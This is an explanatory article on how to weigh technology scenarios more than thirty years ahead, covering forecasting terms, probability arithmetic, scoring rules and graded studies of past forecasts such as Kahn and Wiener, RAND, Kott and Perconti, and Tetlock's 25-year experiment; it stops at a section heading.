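# Technology scenarios more than thirty years ahead and how forecasters should weigh them

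## What a scenario beyond thirty years claims

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to predict what will happen ten or more years from now. The ten-year threshold is a convention, used by Muehlhauser (2019) in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum's reference entry *Long-range forecasting* gives the same figure but notes that no definition is generally accepted. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Horizons of more than thirty years are common in writing about transformative technologies, which would have effects on the economy and society comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

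Three examples illustrate much of the range of these scenarios. Machines able to do all human work are the most studied. Writers often call AI at about this level artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions differ. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Commercial fusion power is electricity generated by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun, and sold at a price customers will pay. Physicists have produced fusion reactions for decades, but no company yet sells electricity from them.

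### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and a usable one includes a date and a probability, such as "there is a 20% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity to a national grid before 2060." A projection is a statement of what follows if certain assumptions hold, for example "if construction costs fall by 5% a year, fusion will undercut gas in 2062." A scenario is a connected description of how the future might go, usually containing several claims and often no probability.

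Climate scientists distinguish scenarios and projections from predictions. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions, and says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Projections differ from predictions because they are "conditional on assumptions" that may or may not come true. A modeller picks a scenario for emissions, feeds it into a climate model and gets a projection of temperature. The IPCC used four such scenarios in its 2013–14 assessment, without claiming that the world would follow any one of them. The best estimates of warming by 2100 ranged from below 2°C under the lowest scenario to above 4°C under the highest.

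The difference between a forecast and a projection matters when someone checks the result. A forecaster who gave fusion a 95% chance of arriving before 2060 has done badly if it has not arrived by then. A projection fails only if its assumptions held and the result did not follow. If a projection assumed that costs would fall by 5% a year and they did not, the person who made it can fairly cite that to explain a miss, provided that nobody presented the projection as a forecast beforehand. A chart that extends a trend line to 2070 is a projection that assumes the trend continues, and it becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely that assumption is.

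### Possible, plausible, probable

"Possible" means that no known constraint rules a thing out, so even an event with a one-in-a-billion chance is possible. "Plausible" means that people judge a thing credible enough to consider. It has no agreed measure, and scholars dispute what the word should mean. "Probable", as used here, means only that someone has assigned the thing a probability, which may be small.

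Ordinary prose often blurs the difference between "plausible" and "likely". In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay, a researcher who had spent a year on brain emulation calls it "plausible" that readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, and in the same sentence calls this "likely in the next few decades". One reader could take that as 30% and another as 80%. In the long-range exercises that Muehlhauser looked at, forecasters often did not state their confidence, or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which people attach to very different degrees of confidence. Without numbers, nobody can tell how well a forecaster did. Someone whose predictions came true half the time did well if she held each with 50% confidence, but badly if she held each with 90%.

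Some planners deliberately leave out probabilities. *Ways of Characterizing the Future*, a diagram from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, sorts scenarios by plausibility instead. Defence planners prepare for a contingency without waiting for agreement on its odds, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked. That is a good reason to write scenarios, but a planner with one budget and five plausible scenarios still needs some kind of weighting to decide how much each deserves.

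### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "brain emulation will transform the economy by 2080" contains four claims: that brain emulation is possible, that someone will build it, that it will arrive by 2080, and that it will transform the economy. A person can accept any of these and doubt the next, and evidence for one is mostly useless for judging the others.

Whether brain emulation is possible depends on physics and biology, and on what counts as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves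 out, it would probably make one up.

The fruit fly is the nearest thing to a test so far. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that the brain model takes only two things from measurement, which neurons connect and at how many points. Everything else comes either from another model's predictions or from a single value that the modellers gave to every neuron. A newer fly map prompted a wave of similar demonstrations in September, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations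 whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. By the stricter definition, the question is still open even for an insect, although the fly models show that a wiring map alone can predict some real behaviour.

Whether anyone will build a technology depends on money, motive and law. Airlines flew supersonic passenger jets for a quarter of a century and then stopped for reasons unrelated to physical possibility. For brain emulation, the relevant facts include staffing and cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for the images plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing, over as long as 17 years. The Asimov Press essay now puts it at about $100 million and five years,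 but that is a projection from three recent techniques, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with them. If the lower figure is roughly right, a single rich donor could pay for the map, which makes it more likely that somebody will try.

The scenario also makes a claim about the date. Two people can agree that emulation is possible and that someone will eventually build it, but disagree by a century about when. To estimate the date, people use trends such as the fall in the cost of reconstructing one neuron, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

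A scenario also makes a claim about effects, and the evidence for that claim comes from economic history. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists from its deployment in ordinary products and from the start of measurable change in society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. With the same lag, brain emulation would have to exist between 2040 and 2060 to transform the economy by 2080, so predicting that transformation is a bolder claim than it looks. The same lag may not apply, since software spreads faster than factory wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But user counts don't measure output, so this is weaker evidence against a long lag than it first appears.

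The whole sentence is true only if all four claims are true, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier claims hold. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the technology is possible, 80% that it will be built if it is possible, 80% that it will arrive in time if it is built, and 80% that it will have the stated effects if it arrives in time. The chance that the whole sentence is true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. People who feel fairly sure of each step often feel fairly sure of the whole scenario, even though in this example it is more likely false than true.

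Small changes in wording can also change the claim. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. Despite the similar definitions, researchers in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment, but the definition requires only that the machines could be built. It is more likely that people answer differently when they picture occupations instead of tasks. If so, a date from such a survey means little without the exact question. The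 gap also explains why AI belongs among the distant cases, even though many current forecasts put AGI in the 2030s.

### Why thirty years

Several incentives for accurate forecasting disappear at about thirty years, though there is no sharp cutoff. A forecaster who is forty today will have retired by then. Investors seldom have money at stake on anything later, because the longest bond that the United States Treasury regularly sells matures in thirty years, and only a few governments and universities have issued hundred-year bonds.

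Institutions also change, including those that supply the data needed to check a forecast. A 1967 forecast said precisely that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. When researchers hired by Open Philanthropy tried to check it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15, so they had to guess whether the forecast was right.

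Scored forecasts become scarce at horizons well short of thirty years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues could not finish grading a set of 25-year forecasts until 2022, and the 100-year forecasts they collected at the same time come due in 2097. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies went back to check the results. Anyone who wants to weigh a claim about 2070 therefore has to rely on forecasts with shorter horizons, or on evidence other than a track record.

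### How to grade a forecast

Grading a forecast starts with resolving it, which means judging whether it came true by criteria fixed in advance. One 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The usual grade for a forecast on a resolved question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always saying 50% earns 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by saying 50% on every question.

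Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Suppose Ana gives each of ten fusion companies a 20% chance of producing electricity by some date, and two of them do. Her calibration is perfect, since events she gave a 20% chance happened 20% of the time, and her average Brier score is 0.16. Ben gives 90% to the two companies that succeeded and 10% to the eight that failed. His average score is 0.01, which is lower and therefore better, because he could tell which companies would succeed. Tetlock and colleagues call this separate skill refinement.

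Neither calibration nor the Brier score helps much in judging a forecast of a single distant scenario, such as "brain emulation by 2080". Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and the Brier score barely distinguishes small probabilities. If the event never happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025, a tiny difference given that their probabilities differed by a factor of five. Logarithmic scoring gives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It separates the two forecasters better if the event does occur, with penalties of 4.6 and 3.0, compared with Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.90.

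### From a yearly chance to a long one

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Even with a small hazard rate, the probability that the event happens at some point becomes large over a long horizon, and people are bad at guessing how fast it grows.

The calculation goes through the chance that nothing happens. If the yearly chance is *f*, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *f*. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through *T* years is that number multiplied by itself *T* times, and whatever remains is the chance of at least one occurrence:

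P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Here is the same formula for other rates and spans:

| Yearly chance | Over 30 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 86.7% |
| 5% | 78.5% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

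Adding or averaging yearly chances gives the wrong probability for a long period. With a 1% yearly hazard, adding gives 100% over a century, which would make the event certain, and 150% over 150 years, which is impossible. Adding is accurate enough when the total is small. For example, 0.1% a year over thirty years comes to 3.0% whether the chances are added or compounded. Averaging a 1% yearly hazard over a century gives 1%, which treats the whole century as no riskier than a single year.

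The formula depends on two assumptions that fit technology poorly. The first is that the hazard stays constant from year to year. The chance of a human brain emulation next year is practically zero because nobody has the necessary map of the brain, but the chance would rise as the missing pieces arrived. Forecasters can easily account for a changing hazard by multiplying together each year's chance of nothing happening and subtracting the product from 1.

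The assumption that years are independent is harder to fix, because the same unknown facts affect every year. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some obstacle makes a technology impossible, and that otherwise the hazard is 2% a year. Her average hazard for the first year is 1%, as in the nuclear example. Over a century, though, her probability should be about 43% (half of 86.7%), not the 63.4% that an independent 1% hazard each year would give. It can never exceed 50%, however long the period.

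## Old technology forecasts graded against what happened

Many long-range technology forecasts have now reached their target dates, so one way to judge a claim about 2070 is to check how claims about 2000 and 2020 turned out. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that it is hard to learn much from the old exercises. The few studies he found that had graded large collections of long-range forecasts all had serious weaknesses, as did a new study he commissioned. The hit rates in these studies run from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread seems to come from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a hit.

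### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong, such as a 1964 forecast of a data store with "wide access". Another forecast from that year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A grader could mark it true if playing chess well counts as having a high IQ, because a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but false if the machine must be able to reason about anything.

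Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, as with the 1967 forecast about the American population. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins (2018) encountered forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast dates.

Because forecasters rarely gave probabilities, a grader can usually count hits but can't measure calibration. The count is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score a naive method would get on the same questions. A forecaster can score well just by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a straight-line extension of the existing trend, but hardly any of the old exercises allow this.

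The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Few exercises planned to check the answers, and few had forecasters compete on the same questions. Some that did plan a check used a scoring rule that rewards exaggeration. When the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%. The Brier score squares the difference, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

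Muehlhauser also worries about how to interpret the results, even if the grading is sound. One forecasting method may beat another because its users picked easier questions, since nobody assigned methods to questions at random. The forecasters of the 1960s may also differ too much from today's for their record to be a good guide. Many of Muehlhauser's colleagues had spent hours practising calibration, and they knew from later research that starting from a base rate often helps. But we should expect them to do better only if such training also helps with long-range forecasts.

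### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a founder of scenario writing, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For a 2002 paper, Richard Albright had eight judges each rate every forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", meaning "what were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2017) found this method reasonable enough that he saw little point in repeating the work.

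About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is harder to determine. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser works out a lower limit from the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, each item on the main list had to be above 83%. Forecasters who give 90% to each of 100 events, 45 of which happen, get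 an average Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

The book is good evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but much weaker evidence that they lacked insight, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected. Mullins's team later checked 32 forecasts from it under a stricter rule about dates and counted 12 hits, or 37.5%. This is close to the earlier result, but the samples and rules differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

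### The RAND panel and fifteen other documents

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US military, published one of the first big studies to use the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Mullins's evaluation of their forecasts is rough but usable.

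Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for Mullins, partly for their analytical rigour. One quoted other people's forecasts, which left 16. The team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

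The 30% rule can count a forecast as correct even if it missed its date. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, but it passed 380 around 2005, within the eight years either way that the rule would allow.

Overall, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Gordon and Helmer's panel did much worse, with 11 of 61, or 18% (the study's own table prints 16.4%). Excessive optimism does not explain all of its failures. When events forecast by expert panels did happen, they came on average six years earlier than predicted, and under the 30% rule an invention that arrives much earlier than forecast is a miss. A planner who only wanted to know what would exist by a given date would have graded the panel higher.

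Nearly half of the RAND forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. One was that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942, so the researchers grading the forecast assumed they were misreading it.

Trend analysis from numerical data did best, at 48%, and expert judgment scored only 16%. The gap may reflect different questions rather than different methods. The expert figure comes almost entirely from the RAND study, while the trend figure comes from three documents by NASA and United Nations bodies, which chose their own questions. City populations, for example, may be easier to forecast than inventions.

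Mullins also reports that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the test behind this claim found only that no method did significantly worse than guessing. The expert forecasts scored below the guess, at 17% after outliers were removed. The larger samples for trends, models and scenarios do look better than guessing, although Muehlhauser did not find the 21% figure convincing.

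Mullins found similar success rates for forecasts at ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and beyond 20 years (36%). These rates don't show equal skill, because the allowed error grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast counts as a success if the event happens within three years of the predicted date, while a thirty-year forecast has nine years on either side.

Mullins also concluded that forecasters are as likely to predict an event too late as too early. But an error in years can be measured only if the event has happened, which was true for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in that analysis. The other 187 were excluded from this comparison, though many of them must have been too optimistic. The conclusion is therefore compatible with the view in *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on general reading rather than a count, that futurists judge feasibility fairly well but expect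 things too soon.

### Military forecasts for 2020

The most favourable large study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", from five sources written in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer.

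Ten senior Army scientists each marked the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement scored 1 if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world, whether or not armies had widely adopted it. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

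The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also offer two more generous measures. The first counts every statement that earned at least half marks, which gives 66 of 81, or 81%. The second counts every statement that pointed to a field with real progress and active research, which gives 72, or 89%. The second measure is too easy to pass. A 1970 forecast that fusion plants would be selling electricity by 2000 would count, since fusion research has advanced and still attracts money.

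In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. This matches the 2018 result, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with that of Fye and colleagues, who found in 2013 that only 14% of technology forecasts with horizons above ten years succeeded. Fye and colleagues used the 30% window, which can count a forecast as a failure if the technology arrives early, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020 and gave partial credit. The success rate also depends on which forecasts are graded. Mullins applied the 30% window to long-range technology forecasts from a different set of documents and found that 37% succeeded.

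Kott and Perconti made the test harder by treating "possible, if research goes well" as a flat "will be available", and by grading two years before the forecasts came due. They made it easier by, for example, dropping statements too vague to assess. The most serious gap, as they acknowledge, is that they did not count unforecast technologies that had appeared by 2020, so the 76% figure does not reflect those misses.

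### Why information technology scored higher

Statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4% or 3.5% of the time, depending on whether half marks count as successes. Statements about weapons that fire at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50, and those about sensing scored highest, at 0.95. Albright had found the same pattern in *The Year 2000*, where about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications came true but fewer than half of those in other fields did.

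Albright's explanation was that the cost of computing and communications was already falling steadily in 1967 and their power was rising, so a forecaster could forecast well by assuming both trends would continue. Kott and Perconti are more cautious, calling the reasons "far from obvious" and suggesting that the nature and maturity of the technologies matter.

Albright's explanation is probably at least part of the answer. A forecaster who expected drones to carry better cameras could rely on progress in ordinary electronics, which a huge civilian market paid for. An electromagnetic gun has its own problems of power supply, heat and wear, and no civilian market was paying to solve them. But the information forecasts may also have been closer to what already existed in the 1990s, and the study has no measure of difficulty to rule this out. Either way, the 0.87 is a poor guide to fusion power,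 which has more in common with the physical systems.

### What 76% is worth without a baseline

How good a forecaster's score is depends on how well a simple rule would have done. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 100 technologies will be in use in 25 years, and gets 76 right. A naive rule predicts yes if a working prototype exists today and no if it doesn't. Of the 100 technologies, 60 have prototypes, and 52 of these come into use. Of the 40 without prototypes, 33 do not. The rule therefore gets 85 right without any knowledge of the subject. It makes 15 errors to the forecaster's 24, so her clients would have done better to use the rule. If the rule had got only 50 right, she would have made about half as many errors as it did.

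Nobody knows what such a rule would have scored on Kott and Perconti's list. Some items needed little foresight. One forecast was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared. The judges mostly gave this forecast half marks, perhaps because of the word "combat". The list also includes near-opposites, one of which will usually turn out right. For example, one source forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another forecast no such guns on ground or air platforms.

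A small study that Kott and Perconti cite comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen over the next thirty years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time. So the forecasters probably had some skill, though someone who simply expected nothing to change might have done as well.

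### Three science fiction writers, a list of futurists and their graders

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, challenged the common view that thinking about the distant future is hopeless. He had a stake in the question because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions, and Arb graded predictions only from their nonfiction.

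Arb searched about a third of that nonfiction and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's figures cover horizons of thirty years or more and leave out the ambiguous cases:

| | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult only | Difficult, technology, clear date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
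| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Asimov's success rate ranges from 44% to 83% depending on the column. Counting ambiguous cases as misses lowers his overall rate to 35% and his highest to 50%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The difficulty ratings are also disputable. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult but later revised the rating, and Karnofsky disagreed with the revision. The last column has only eleven predictions for Clarke and six for Asimov, so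 a few such revisions could change its percentages a lot.

Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He rated Heinlein poorly because the predictions Heinlein got right included safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel. He concedes that there is no clear benchmark and that others might judge the same predictions differently.

The programmer Dan Luu, who graded mostly different people, reached a much harsher view. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were clear enough to grade and had come due. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu's main complaint is that the futurists who did badly tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and that they rarely studied their own mistakes.

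For contrast, Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Yegge scored 50% on the predictions as written. With the credit futurists often get for being right about the general direction, he scores between seven and eight out of nine, around 30 percentage points higher.

Graders disagree widely about Kurzweil's record. He has claimed 86% accuracy, based on 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones out of 147. Luu put his accuracy at 7%, using a list that a supporter had cited as evidence for the 86%. Outside graders have also assessed the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, they rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, they rated 52% flatly false, and misses outnumbered hits by almost three to one. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a write-up of one of these gradings,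 calls him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they ask different questions. Luu asks which methods deserve trust, so a 7% hit rate counts heavily against Kurzweil's way of extending curves. Karnofsky asks whether a serious forecast about the distant future deserves any attention. For something as important as transformative AI, he thinks a 50% hit rate on hard questions is plenty, and that even a record as poor as Heinlein's would not justify ignoring the subject. That is a reasonable argument for studying a scenario, but not for assigning it a 50% probability. A forecaster's hit rate is an average over predictions of very different difficulty, and machines that can do all human work would be harder to predict than phones with screens.

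A high hit rate can also come from caution. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan had won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by taking the safe side when other people made rash claims. Luu adds that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Such a record is therefore of little use for judging which big changes are coming.

### Dates for human-level AI

The evidence on AI forecasts is mostly about patterns in the predictions, since many of the predicted dates have yet to arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the middle of the twentieth century. They tested the Maes–Garreau law, a popular suspicion that people place the event just before the end of their own lives, in time to benefit from it. They found that the predicted dates did not cluster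 near the end of each predictor's expected lifespan.

In one collection of AI predictions, more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions varied widely and looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to give little weight to any one person's date, even an expert's. It is a weaker reason to think that human-level AI is far off, because people who always predict it in 20 years will eventually be right. The collection is also likely to lean towards early dates, since people who expect nothing for a century have less reason to publish a prediction.

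### Remembered forecasts and the futurists' reply

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on remembered examples. Supporters cite Asimov's 1964 essay about 2014, which the press praised when that year arrived, while skeptics can cite the IBM president who supposedly predicted a world market for five computers. People remember both stories because they are striking, and have forgotten the dull or half-right forecasts.

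With enough forecasters, some will have impressive records by luck alone. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right, and about eleven will get at least nine. A single forecaster can also accumulate successes by making many predictions. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to advertise.

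The remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results, as Karnofsky and Luu both tried to do. But Luu admits that he picked Yegge because he remembered him being right. He defends the choice on the grounds that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him, which is a fair but limited test.

Many professional futurists would say that grading forecasts for accuracy misses the point. Hines, a futurist who taught the subject at the University of Houston, argues in the 2009 article *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* that a good forecast "is not necessarily a correct one". On this view, a forecast should make clients think and act differently, and a correct one that nobody uses has achieved nothing. Hines admits that clients who hear this answer often ask about accuracy anyway. The argument is a sound defence of a planning exercise, since a company may be glad it prepared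 for an oil shock even if the shock never comes. But a forecast written to stimulate thought is poor evidence that the event will happen, and anyone who defends it on those grounds should not also cite it as a probability.

With 16 years to go, Hines graded 107 forecasts for 2025 from a book he had worked on in the mid-1990s. His grades averaged 4.05 out of 5, while those from more than a dozen colleagues in his professional association averaged 3.42. He classed 66% of the forecasts as "on track" and compared this with a 68% hit rate that another futurist had found for some forecasts from 1967. The two figures are not comparable, because "on track" was itself a forecast. For example, the book had said that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall by a third from its 1990 level. Hines marked this as on track, although he wrote that it would not happen by 2025 if present trends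 continued. He gave the same mark to a forecast that ships would be harvesting Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions such as Saudi Arabia and the Australian outback, which nobody was doing by the end of 2025.

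## Experiments on how accuracy falls with distance

Most old technology forecasts lacked probabilities and answered questions that the forecasters had picked themselves. An experiment avoids both problems because a researcher writes the questions, asks people for probabilities at several horizons, and waits for the outcomes. Few researchers will wait 25 years, and the best-known study that ran that long covered politics rather than technology. Prediction websites supply far more data, but over much shorter periods. Recently, researchers have also tried to avoid the wait by training language models only on old text.

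### Twenty-five years of nuclear proliferation and borders

Tetlock and colleagues used forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each person estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates ranged from Pakistan and North Korea, which had active weapons programmes, to Sweden, which had abandoned one. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession (as in Canada or Sudan) or through war or negotiation (as between Russia and Ukraine).

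The researchers wanted questions that were neither impossible, like who will be the American president in 25 years, nor trivial, like whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon. Nuclear status and borders fit because they change, but slowly. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years and so are counted twice, which gives five events in 42 questions, a 25-year base rate of 12%. Nine of the 40 borders (23%) changed.

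Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, and nine in 1997 as experts on borders, all by their own description of their work. Here are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proliferation:** experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No-change rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
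| **Borders:** experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No-change rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero, and the base-rate rule gives every event the frequency that later turned out to be correct. The base-rate rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

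At 25 years, the proliferation experts had about half the error of the base-rate rule, and the non-experts did slightly better than the rule. Experts on borders had no advantage over anyone else. Averaged over all three horizons, experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057 on proliferation, compared with 0.097 and 0.092 on borders. Those averages make the long-range record look better than it was, because they include the easier five-year questions.

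The proliferation experts did well because they could distinguish the countries that would go on to declare and test nuclear weapons from those that would not. For countries that did so within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72%, and non-experts 52%. For countries that did not, experts had given 9% and non-experts 13%. For border changes that happened, experts had given a probability of 37%, slightly lower than the non-experts' 41%.

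Tetlock and colleagues also report that error grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on proliferation. This is the ratio of two slopes, 0.005 and 0.002 Brier points a year. Both slopes are rounded, so the ratio could be from about 1.8 to 3.7, even before allowing for sampling error.

Error would grow with distance even if skill didn't fade, because more events happen in 25 years than in five. Rare events are easier to score well on, since a forecaster can say "no" every time and seldom be wrong. The base-rate rule has the true frequency built in, yet its error rises by 0.08 in both subjects between five years and 25. A better measure of skill is how far the forecasters beat that rule. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. On proliferation, the experts' error was two-thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half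 lower at 25. So skill faded with distance in both subjects, but some remained at 25 years.

### How much weight the study can bear

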